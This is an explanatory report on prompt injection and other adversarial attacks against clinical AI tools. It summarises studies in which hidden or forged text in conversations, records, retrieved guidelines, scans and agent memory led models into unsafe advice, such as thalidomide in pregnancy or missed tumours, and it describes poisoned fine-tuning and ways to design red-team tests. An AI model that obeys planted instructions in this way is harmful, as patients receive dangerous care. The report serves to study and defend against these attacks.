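# Adversarial robustness testing of medical AI: what regulators expect and what prompt-injection disclosures imply for clinical use

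## Clinical language models, prompt injection and who oversees them

Adversarial robustness is how well a system works when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. In medicine, the subject now centres on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. This lets them answer questions, summarise records and draft letters. In this report, a clinical tool is any product built on such a model that patients or clinicians use for care, whether or not the law treats it as a medical device. These tools are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text or other input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's.

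Doctors and patients already rely on generative AI (AI that produces text or images). Topol's *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* cites a March 2026 American Medical Association survey of 1,700 doctors, in which 72% used it for at least one purpose and 35% used it in decisions about direct patient care.

### One stream of text

A language model takes a single input, a long passage of text that the product's software assembles before each answer. The passage starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might tell the model to act as a hospital's triage assistant and never to recommend a dose. The conversation so far follows, including the user's latest message. Many products also add documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of guidelines or patient records and pastes what it finds into the same passage. The software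 then splits the passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly calculates which token is likely to come next and adds it.

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of input and only predicts the next token, so nothing in its calculation separates the two. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with an older problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary website field and the database runs them. Engineers fixed this with the parameterised query, which passes the visitor's entry to the database in a form that it can never execute, but language models have no equivalent.

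Developers use tags to separate the system prompt, the user's words and any retrieved material, and they train models to give the system prompt more authority than the user, and the user more than a web page. But models do not reliably follow the tags. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the trace that a tag leaves. When they applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening, they found that how the text sounded outweighed its label. One type of text registered as that type with 85% probability when correctly tagged, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's.

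The gardening conversation is a case study on one fairly small model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. The amount of confusion the classifiers detected also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where they detected the least confusion to 70% where they detected the most.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that turn instructions and data into the same internal representation without enforcing a separation between them. The proof leaves room for other designs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists some candidates, including blocks of input that cannot act as commands and outside software that decides which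 content may authorise an action. It describes today's labels and warnings as useful engineering that falls short of a hard security boundary. David C is more pessimistic. He warns that developers may never prevent prompt injection as they did SQL injection, and that a language model may be the wrong choice where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The disagreement changes little for a hospital buying a product now, because the models on sale do not enforce the separation.

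### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The most widely useful definitions are in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of texts described above, in which software attaches untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party.

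In direct injection, the attacker is the user and enters the instruction in the conversation. In indirect injection, the instruction sits in material that the model reads, such as a referral letter, a web page, an image or a retrieved guideline. The attacker may never open the product, and the person harmed is often its user. David C gives an example from recruitment, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the application. An attack on a hospital's triage tool through a referral letter works in the same way. In an early medical study, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2024) made the general point that any information a model receives while it runs can carry an injection.

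A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its rules forbid. Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap, but either can occur without the other. If a patient overrides a chatbot's instructions and gets dosing advice that those instructions prohibit, the input is both. If the patient only makes the chatbot skip its triage questions, the input is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the output contains nothing forbidden. A request presented as fiction may draw out forbidden advice without affecting the developer's other instructions, which makes it a jailbreak but arguably not an injection.

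Definitions of jailbreaking differ. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as related to direct prompt injection but distinct from it. Vassilev and colleagues class it as an attack by the user, but also describe jailbreaks delivered through a malicious document. The "jailbreak" figures in two test reports may therefore cover different kinds of attack.

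### Poisoned data, altered images and ordinary mistakes

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which the model learns, so the model is already compromised when a clinic installs it. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical misinformation making up just 0.001% of the training tokens left a model more likely to generate harmful medical text. Models trained on poisoned data still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on clean data.

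Vassilev and colleagues classify a false guideline planted in a RAG store as indirect injection, although security researchers also speak of "knowledge base poisoning". Their classification makes sense because the model itself has not changed, and deleting the document removes the problem. The category's boundary is still blurry, since a forged guideline may contain only a wrong dose and no instruction. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* counts fabricated clinical evidence placed in the model's input as injection. Under a stricter definition it might be called deception instead, but the patient would get the same wrong dose.

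Adversarial examples come from an older line of research, mostly on programs that classify images. Vassilev and colleagues define one as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. In one well-known case, researchers altered stop signs until a vision system classified them as speed-limit signs. The medical counterpart would be a scan with changes too small for a radiologist to notice that flip a classifier's answer from malignant to benign. Those changes push the image across a numerical boundary between two classes and have no meaning in words. Clusmann and colleagues instead put written instructions in their liver scans for a model to read and follow. An image can carry either type of attack, and a defence against one does not necessarily stop the other.

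An ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, can make errors without being attacked. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes how a scribe may omit a relevant negative (such as the patient having no chest pain), insert details nobody mentioned or muddle the order of events. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, the doctors rated most such errors insignificant to moderate and a minority significant to critical.

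The difference between error and attack matters most when someone quotes an accuracy figure. If a hypothetical tool is right on 99% of honest cases but fails whenever anyone tries to mislead it, and one case in 10,000 is hostile, its overall accuracy is 98.99%. No routine audit would detect that drop. But attackers do not choose cases at random. Once they find an input that makes the tool fail, they can use it again on a patient of their choosing.

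Vassilev and colleagues describe the same distinction as average-case versus worst-case performance, and add that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust. A high score on a medical examination is therefore no evidence that a tool will withstand manipulation.

### Clinical tools and their possible attackers

Before testing a tool against manipulation, testers need a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can access and what they want. A chatbot needs a quite different threat model from software that can change a prescription.

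Patient chatbots have the largest audience. Hundreds of millions of people a week ask ChatGPT for health advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, and its developer, OpenAI, opened a dedicated space for them in July 2026. Some chatbots do more than give advice. For example, one from the company Doctronic helps renew prescriptions in Utah. The most likely attacker is the patient, who can make unlimited attempts in private and may want a drug or document that a doctor would refuse. Patients can also be victims if a file they upload or a page the chatbot reads contains planted instructions.

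*From Algorithm to Bedside* describes ambient scribes as perhaps the clinical AI tools that doctors have adopted fastest in the past two years. These tools combine speech recognition with a language model, and their summaries can go into the electronic health record. Anything said in the room becomes input, so a patient or companion could try to steer the note. A third party who can write into the record could also try to do so. Goh and colleagues point out that imported clinical notes or external documents could contain instructions, which a documentation tool would then process with the rest of the text.

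Decision support tools answer clinicians' questions or suggest diagnoses and treatments. Many search for sources first, so an outsider could attack them by planting a web page or tampering with a stored guideline. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* adds that a compromised plug-in, or the software that passes messages between the user and the model, could insert text without the doctor or patient knowing.

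Agents are the most worrying kind of system because they call a model repeatedly and let its output trigger actions, such as looking up a record, sending a message or changing an order. The attackers are the same as for other systems, but a successful injection can trigger such actions instead of only altering the model's text output. David C suggests judging the danger by imagining that the attacker had direct access to every function the agent can use, which in a hospital could include access to the medication list.

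In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the subject, so the exact shares deserve some caution. It also found that 72% of health industry leaders said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department, which is at least as troubling because a hospital cannot write a threat model for a tool it does not know it has.

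### Who oversees what

No single body is responsible for all these tools, and many of them are not regulated as medical devices. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that meets a legal definition of "device". Congress has excluded administrative software, electronic patient records and some decision support for clinicians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2026, apparently none used generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate such devices and received hundreds of comments. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, describes a policy still to be written. The federal health department, the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities oversee products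 outside the FDA's remit, according to HIT Consultant (2025). States have been passing laws on chatbots, on the use of AI by insurers and care providers, and on telling people when they are dealing with AI, as Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) records. They also apply older licensing and consumer-protection laws, a trend that Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* notes. Assurance bodies, which set or check standards but are not regulators, are also involved. The Joint Commission, which accredits US health care organisations, has issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI and plans a voluntary certification open to more than 22,000 accredited organisations, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026). Responsibility is divided in other countries too. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI scribes in the UK and Australia,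 found expectations scattered across departments, regulators and intergovernmental bodies.

Scribes show how much classification can matter. The FDA has signalled that some documentation software counts as administrative support, though Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds the agency's view of the wider range of products unclear. *Beyond Time Saved* objects to treating scribes mainly as office tools, because later clinicians base their decisions on the notes. That objection seems right, since an attacker who adds a false allergy to a note or removes a symptom can affect the next prescription, even if no device regulator has examined the software that wrote the note.

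## How manipulated input reaches a clinical model, and what experiments measured

Hostile text can enter a clinical tool by five routes: the conversation, documents and notes attached to a case, guidelines the software retrieves, images, and records the tool saves in one session and reads in a later one. On every route, the text becomes part of the single input the model uses to predict its answer. The routes differ in who can insert the text and whether anyone is likely to notice it. Researchers have tested all five, nearly always in simulation. They defined success in different ways, so a success rate of 94% on one route and 41% on another doesn't mean the first is more dangerous.

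### The conversation

A planted claim or command in a user's message can lead the model to give advice it would otherwise withhold. The user may have typed the claim or command, or compromised software may have added it before the message reached the model.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, which appeared in December 2025 in the journal *JAMA Network Open*, simulated this second situation in 12 scripted consultations with three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku. Each consultation had six turns, which covered the first complaint, a treatment request, a recommendation, a safety question and follow-up advice. In the attacked version, a program added hidden text to the message at the third turn. Some of this text used the patient's details to make a product seem suitable. In the most dangerous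 scenarios, it cited invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts. Each scenario ran three times per model with the added text and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls.

An attack succeeded if the model recommended an unsafe or contraindicated treatment at the fourth turn. The models made such recommendations in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite failed in every attacked dialogue. Claude-3-haiku failed in 30 of 36, and was the only model that refused to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea.

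Five clinicians sorted the scenarios by harm. The moderate level covered red ginseng for conditions such as diabetes, where the danger is a delay in proper care. The high level included ginseng during cancer treatment and the opioid oxycodone for a cough. The extremely high level included thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy and an opioid that interacts dangerously with the patient's antidepressant. The paper reports a 91.7% success rate at this top level (33 of 36 dialogues). But it lists five scenarios there, which makes 45 attacked dialogues, and the only refusals among them are the three for thalidomide. The count should then be 42 of 45, or 93.3%, the figure the paper gives for the high level. The two labels seem to be swapped. The error barely changes the finding, though the abstract uses the 91.7% figure.

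At the fifth turn, the simulated patient asked whether the treatment was safe, which gave the model a chance to correct its recommendation. The bad recommendation was still there at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues (69.4%). It persisted in 14 of 36 dialogues with Claude-3-haiku and in 30 or more with each of the other two models. In the opioid scenarios, half of the attacked dialogues still contained an inappropriate opioid recommendation at the end, but so did 10 of the 36 control dialogues, so the attack explains only part of that result.

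In October 2025 the team repeated the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the three recommended it in the controls. In Claude's one safe run, the planted material appeared in the conversation and the model then corrected itself. With only five runs per model, even a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate of about half.

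The researchers assumed for this test that an attacker had code running in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, and could insert hidden instructions before the patient's first message. An attacker with that much access could often also rewrite the reply on the patient's screen without manipulating the model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a strong model will accept forged medical evidence than that attackers would deliver it this way. It also tested bare models through their makers' programming interfaces, so a finished health product with its own checks might do better or worse.

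### Invented facts and hostile suppliers

A question can mislead a model without instructing it to do anything. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

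Across 5,400 answers, the failure rate ranged from 50% to 82% depending on the model and prompting method. A short caution in the prompt cut the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o, the best performer, dropped from 53% to 23%. Setting the model's randomness to zero made no significant difference. *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where several of the researchers work, includes a call for tools that can spot dubious input and respond with caution.

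This is input manipulation but not prompt injection, because no attacker's instruction displaces the developer's or the user's. The model does the user's task on a false premise, and a clinician who misremembered the name of a test could cause the same failure by accident. The forged meta-analyses in the thalidomide scenario are closer to injection because they push the model towards a drug the attacker chose. The outcome here is also milder, since an answer that explains a non-existent blood test is wrong but may not change anyone's treatment. The 66% and the 94.4% therefore measure different things and are not directly comparable.

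The attacker may also supply the tool. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) considered two versions of this in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. In one, the maker of a customised chatbot hides malicious text in the system prompt, where users cannot see it. In the other, the attacker fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on corrupted examples and passes it on for others to install. The researchers tested both on summaries of 200 real discharge notes, with tasks from prevention, treatment and diagnosis.

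Malicious prompts cut the share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended a COVID-19 vaccine from 88% to 6%. They raised its rate of recommending a dangerous drug combination from 1% to 61%, and its rate of suggesting an MRI scan from 30% to 94%. With poisoned fine-tuning, the same three rates were 20%, 60% and 97%. Benchmark scores hardly changed, as in the poisoning experiment that Goh and colleagues cite. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, GPT-4o scored 78.9% after training on the poisoned vaccine examples and 81.9% after training on clean ones.

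Yang and colleagues also found that Llama-3.3 70B was more susceptible than the older Llama-2 models, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. One medical model, PMC-Llama 13B, seemed to resist the malicious prompts, but the researchers attributed this to its poor ability to interpret instructions in general. Some models also behaved oddly before any attack. Llama-2 70B, for example, initially recommended the vaccine for only 8% of patients, so its drop to 0.5% is weak evidence about the effect of manipulation. The results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are more informative because both models behaved sensibly before the attack.

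### Documents and notes

A clinical tool may read a referral letter, notes imported from another hospital, or paragraphs a clinician copied from an earlier visit. If an outsider has added a sentence to any of these, the model may base its diagnosis or plan on that sentence.

In *The Model Knows Better* (October 2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner measured how a single added passage affected a model's answers to 591 MedQA questions, each describing a patient. They placed a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer at the end of each record. Of the eight kinds of passage they wrote, two gave the model an instruction and six used persuasion, for instance by attributing the wrong answer to a team of specialists. An attack succeeded if the system answered correctly without the passage but gave the attacker's answer with it.

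The researchers expected that several models working together might do better than one. In a multi-agent system, copies of a model take on clinical roles, discuss the case and settle on a joint answer, so a colleague might catch a planted claim. They tested two such systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, as well as single models. The rates were:

| System | Underlying model | Correct answers changed to the attacker's choice |
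|---|---|---|
| Single model | Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7% |
| MDAgents | Qwen3.8-27B | 26.8% |
| MedAgents | Qwen3.8-27B | 21.7% |
| Single model | Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2% |
| MDAgents | Llama-3.3-70B | 60.9% |

Discussion among agents helped a little in one system and made results worse in another. Neither discussion nor voting offers much protection when every agent reads the same contaminated record. Without an attack, most agents in an MDAgents team running on Llama agreed on a wrong answer for about one record in five. With the forged passage added, they did so for almost two thirds of records, and the answer was nearly always the attacker's.

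In one of the paper's examples, MDAgents recommended preventive zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV, then switched to recommending reassurance after reading one added note that cited expert consensus. Such notes are hard to filter because they contain no command. The best existing defence against each type of attack protected MDAgents from both kinds of passage that gave instructions, but the expert-consensus note still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

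The models had the knowledge to do better. Sakib and colleagues took models that had followed a planted passage, showed them the passage separately, and asked them to compare its claim with the patient's findings. The models rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases, and the researchers built a defence on this result. Eyal Klang, who leads work on generative AI at Mount Sinai, describes a similar weakness in an article from HLTH (2026), a health-industry events company. He says models tend to accept confident clinical language as true without checking it. According to the article, the original error may come from another AI tool. A detail invented by an ambient scribe could therefore mislead the next model that reads the note, even without an attacker.

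### Retrieved guidelines

With RAG, an attacker needs access only to a source that the software searches, not to the patient's record. If the attacker plants or alters a document there, the model may present its contents as current guidance, with a citation.

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a real guideline from a doctored one. For each of 500 emergency and hospital cases, the models compared two excerpts, one authentic and one with a single harmful change, and chose the one they judged more trustworthy. The 21 models made 10,500 choices and picked the doctored version in 40.6% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

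The models failed most often when the change could hurt a patient. They chose the doctored guideline in 61.7% of cases where it lacked a drug warning, and in about 54% to 55% where someone had removed allergy information, removed a contraindication or altered a dose. They chose it in 11.9% of cases where the change was an outdated version label. An explicit command to prefer the doctored text succeeded in 43.8%, less often than deleting a warning. The rates by type need some caution because the counts behind them total about 12,000, which is more than the number of decisions. Some cases may have been counted in more than one category.

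The order of the excerpts mattered more than which model was choosing. The models picked the first excerpt in 72.7% of decisions. They identified the real guideline 82.3% of the time when it came first and 36.7% when it came second. In two thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two texts as equivalent. An attacker who could push a forged guideline to the top of the search results would gain a good deal from its position alone. However, a tool in actual use would rarely face this exact choice, because it usually receives several documents, writes an answer from them, and may be able to decline.

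*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) examined the answers themselves. Its Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark contains 9,697 cases built from two public collections of medical questions. They include 2,734 ordinary questions, used to detect needless refusals, and 5,737 borderline cases, many with symptoms or key details obscured. The other 1,226 are attacks, of which 644 are direct injections in the user's question and 582 are indirect injections in a retrieved document. The poisoned documents may, for example, exaggerate weak evidence, play down a contraindication or raise a dose. Two physicians rated a sample of 100 passages for clinical plausibility, and the average score was 4.19 out of 5.

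A grading model, Qwen-2.5-72B, scored each answer for harm from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical or catastrophic). Lee and colleagues report two measures based on these scores. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases that scored 2 (could mislead) or more, and the Clinical Harm Event Rate is the share that scored 3 (serious and capable of causing harm) or more. An answer that misstates the strength of the evidence might count only towards the first, while one that tells a patient with stroke symptoms to stay at home should count towards both.

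The researchers ran 13 openly available models on a held-out portion of the benchmark, with 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks per model. The scoring program often could not read the grading model's replies, and the researchers counted every such case as harmful. The table therefore gives a range where the figures differ. The lower number counts only answers with a readable harmful grade, and the higher number is the main published result.

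| Model, without added defences | Direct: severe harm | Indirect: severe harm | Indirect: moderate harm or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 51–70% | 13% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 54–69% | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 51–66% | 8% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 37–76% | 20% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 34–87% | 34–38% | 56–59% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52–64% | 9% | 64% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 54–72% | 14–16% | 70–72% |
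| MedGemma 4B | 27–88% | 22% | 64% |
| MedGemma 27B | 33–67% | 3–27% | 33–56% |
| Meditron 7B | 10–99% | 55% | 83% |
| Meditron 70B | 15–94% | 45–53% | 73–81% |
| MMed-Llama-3 8B | 25–94% | 22–64% | 50–92% |
| BioMistral 7B | 7–94% | 34–39% | 55–59% |

The direct-injection column cannot support a ranking of the models. Its ranges are very wide, and the medical models at the bottom of the table, which look the most dangerous on the main measure, have the fewest answers actually graded severe. Meditron 7B, for example, has the highest reported rate of severe harm, at 98.5%, but the published figures are consistent only if 8 of its 67 answers received a readable grade. Seven of those 8 were graded severe, and the other 59 count as severe by rule.

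The choice of grader matters even more. Among readable grades for direct attacks on Qwen-2.5 72B, the main grading model rated 60% as severe harm, while two other grading models rated none that way. For Llama-3.1 70B, the three graders' severe-harm rates were 72%, 21% and zero. Two physicians who scored 300 answers agreed well with each other, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the grading model agrees with physicians. Lee and colleagues treat the absolute rates as estimates that depend on their procedure.

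Under each scoring method compared with the main grader, indirect injection produced a much larger share of answers that were moderately harmful but no worse than direct injection did. The questions may partly explain this difference. Of the 644 direct attacks, 600 concern emergency triage, where a wrong answer can easily be dangerous, while 548 of the 582 indirect attacks concern guidelines and research evidence. Because the benchmark varies the injection route and the clinical task together, it cannot show how much of the difference comes from each.

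Lee and colleagues then tried four defence settings. The first strengthened the system prompt by telling the model to prioritise its standing instructions over retrieved text. The second used a small model to rewrite the user's message and remove hostile commands, and the third used one to clean the retrieved documents. The fourth combined the second and third.

Rewriting the message usually helped against direct injection. It lowered the published severe-harm rate from 65.7% to 50.7% for Qwen-2.5 72B and from 86.6% to 68.7% for Llama-3.1 70B. No defence brought any model below 50.7%. Results against poisoned documents were mixed. The combined defence lowered Meditron 70B's rate from 53.1% to 37.5%, but cleaning the documents raised MMed-Llama-3 8B's rate from 64.1% to 75.0%. A stronger system prompt lowered Qwen-2.5 72B's rate from 7.8% to 1.6%, or from five cases to one. All these figures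 count unreadable grades as harmful, so some of the changes may come from the grader.

The defences also introduced errors. With the combined setting, Meditron 70B wrongly refused 33.6% of ordinary questions, up from 16.0%, although Qwen-2.5 72B stayed below 4%. In 14 cases with Llama-3.1 8B, a safe answer became harmful after the small model rewrote the question, because the rewriting removed the patient's clinical details and made the injection more prominent. Lee and colleagues describe these defences as diagnostic tools that are not fit for production, and the results support this. A hospital would have to test a filter together with the model that the filter is meant to protect, using harmless questions as well as attacks.

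The 13 models are now old. In July 2026 the researchers ran a small check on gpt-5.5 and gemini-2.5-pro. Neither model gave a severely harmful answer to any of the 64 poisoned-document cases, a marked improvement on most of the older models. Under direct injection, the two models' published severe-harm rates were still 62.7% and 70.1%, though the same doubts about grading apply. The grader also classed 81% of gpt-5.5's answers to poisoned documents as refusals and 41% as at least moderately harmful, so some answers must have counted as both. Sakib and colleagues ran the benchmark's 582 indirect cases on their own systems with a newer grader and found moderate harm or worse in 27% to 33%. These rates are lower than most in the table, but both the models and the grader had changed.

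### Images

A vision-language model processes images together with text, so it may follow instructions written in an image. An attacker can put one on the black border of a scan, in small or nearly black letters, and the model may leave the tumour out of its report.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their 2024 study, reports the main measurement. The researchers collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three patients for each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and skin photographs. They asked four models to describe each image and made 594 attacks in which added text told the model to call the organ healthy. The instruction was in the typed message, in the image itself or in another image shown first. A physician judged whether each answer missed the lesion.

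The models missed many cancers with no attack at all, so the researchers defined attack success as the increase in the share of missed lesions:

| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |

(The first row's rate is as published, although the rounded figures differ by 35 points.) A model that already misses many tumours has less room to get worse by this measure. Claude 3 Opus has the lowest attack success rate, but it missed more lesions under attack than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

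Attacks worked on all six types of image, with average success from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for microscope slides. Faint lettering was about as effective as clear lettering against GPT-4o and Reka Core but less effective against the two Claude models, perhaps because those models could not read it as well. The researchers also tested two safeguards. One added a reminder about ethical conduct to the prompt, and the other had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. The reminder cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Neither safeguard worked for the other three models, alone or combined. The checking model saw the same image as the first, a problem that Sakib and colleagues later found with groups of agents.

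Clusmann and colleagues suggest that an attacker could alter a scan before it reaches the hospital, for instance at an outside imaging centre that sends its files on an unprotected disc, or while it is being sent to the company that runs the model. A radiologist reading the scan would probably still see the tumour, even without noticing the faint text. The danger is greatest when nobody checks the scan, or when the model's report determines which scans a person reads first.

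All four models date from 2024, and the 18 images all showed cancers that were easy to see. Later work has widened the range of tests without repeating this one on current models. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) lists follow-up studies of surgical decision support, microscope slides and close-up skin images. In the slide study, the misleading text was there by accident. *When Background Matters* (2026) covers six types of imaging and includes examples of misdirected diagnoses from GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. These examples show that stronger models can still fail, but not how often. The 2024 percentages should not be applied to a product on sale now.

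### Stored records that return in later sessions

Some agents keep a memory. After a session, the software saves the request and response, or a summary of them, and retrieves that record as an example to follow when a similar request arrives. A false record can then affect a later session in which nobody enters anything hostile, possibly with a different user.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can plant a malicious record in an agent's memory just by talking to the agent. One agent they tested answers clinicians' questions by searching a database of patient records. The attack aims to make it look up the wrong patient, so that a request for one patient's prescriptions returns another's. Across three types of agent, including one for shopping and one for general questions, the researchers got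 malicious records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the intended wrong behaviour in 76.8%.

The attack depends on a memory that all users share, a design Dong and colleagues consider common. They point out that an attacker could still hijack an account if each user has a separate memory. Whether the memory already held legitimate records turned out to matter more. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a patient-record agent, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate records, two of which concerned the targeted patient. With those records present, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. The genuine records crowded out the planted ones or gave the model a correct pattern to copy.

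That result is encouraging for a system already in heavy use, but it comes from a single pair of patients and 50 variants of the attack. A new installation or a newly registered patient would have little genuine history to protect against the attack. Protection also depends on how the software searches its memory, and this agent used a crude comparison of spelling. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes a different attack that needs only one interaction and continues to work as ordinary records accumulate. It was tested on health topics, among others. The attacks and memory systems differ, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but together they mean that a hospital cannot count on ordinary use to dilute a planted record.

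### How often attacks happen in practice

An attack harms a patient only if someone attempts it, the hostile text reaches the model, the model acts on it, and nobody catches the result. The experiments above mostly estimate how likely the model is to act on hostile text it has received. Lee and colleagues state explicitly that their figures for retrieved documents give the probability of harm once the poisoned document is already in the model's input. They checked that ordinary search software would find the document, but in a pool of only ten. Sakib and colleagues likewise put hostile text in every attacked record and did not study how it might get there.

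The rates could overstate or understate what would happen in a clinic. Most of the researchers tested models without a product's own filters or a clinician to review the answer, which makes harm look more likely. But many also wrote their attacks in advance and did not revise them after a failure, whereas a real attacker could keep trying. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of robustness tests, includes studies that added misleading or distracting text to licensing-examination questions. Such questions are easy to score because they have a known right answer, but they add to the uncertainty because they are tidier than a real patient's record.

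Estimating how often attacks occur would require a study that searches real material for planted text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) does this for the open web, examining how common such text is and what the people who plant it want. Its findings are relevant to clinical tools that search public websites. They cannot be applied to referral letters, scans or a hospital's own guideline store, because the people with access to those sources and their motives are different. None of the clinical experiments described here sampled those sources for attacks, so their success rates cannot be used to estimate how many patients are at risk.

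## How a robustness test is built and scored

In a robustness test, people or programs attack a clinical tool and record how often it fails and how much harm each failure could do. Security staff call this red-teaming. Before calculating a failure rate, testers must decide who the attacker is, what to attack, which attacks to use and what counts as a success. A poor decision on any of these can produce a low failure rate that is weak evidence of robustness.

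This section illustrates the steps with a hypothetical referral assistant that reads letters from family doctors and suggests how soon a specialist should see each patient.

### The attacker and the target

The threat model comes first because it determines what the testers may do. A patient who wants to jump the queue could alter a letter but could not see the assistant's system prompt. A contractor who maintains the software could read the prompt and perhaps rewrite it. Vassilev and colleagues describe these differences as capabilities: sending the model queries, controlling documents it will read, controlling its training data, or changing the model itself. They also sort attackers by goal, and each goal calls for a different test:

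| Attacker's goal | What it could mean for the referral assistant |
|---|---|
| Availability: stop the tool working | One letter makes the assistant produce output that the booking software cannot read |
| Integrity: change the result | An urgent referral comes out as routine |
| Privacy: obtain restricted information | A summary includes details from another patient's record |
| Misuse: get forbidden content | A user obtains dosing advice that the assistant's rules prohibit |

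The usual mistake in robustness testing is to assume a weak attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) follows the older convention in computer security of assuming that attackers know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power. A hospital can rarely test a product this way because it sees only the product's answers, while the developer can inspect everything. If the hospital's attacks all fail, that is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same result from a well-informed team at the developer.

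Next, the testers choose whether to test the bare model or the whole product. The bare model is cheaper to test, and the *JAMA Network Open* study used it. But the product adds a system prompt, document search, filters and sometimes functions that can change a record. Some of these additions stop attacks, while others give attackers new routes.

Testing only the whole product doesn't show why an attack failed. If a hostile letter has no effect, the model may have ignored it, or a filter may have removed it first. If the filter removed it, a later change to the filter could expose the model. Running the same attacks on both the product and the model alone shows which happened.

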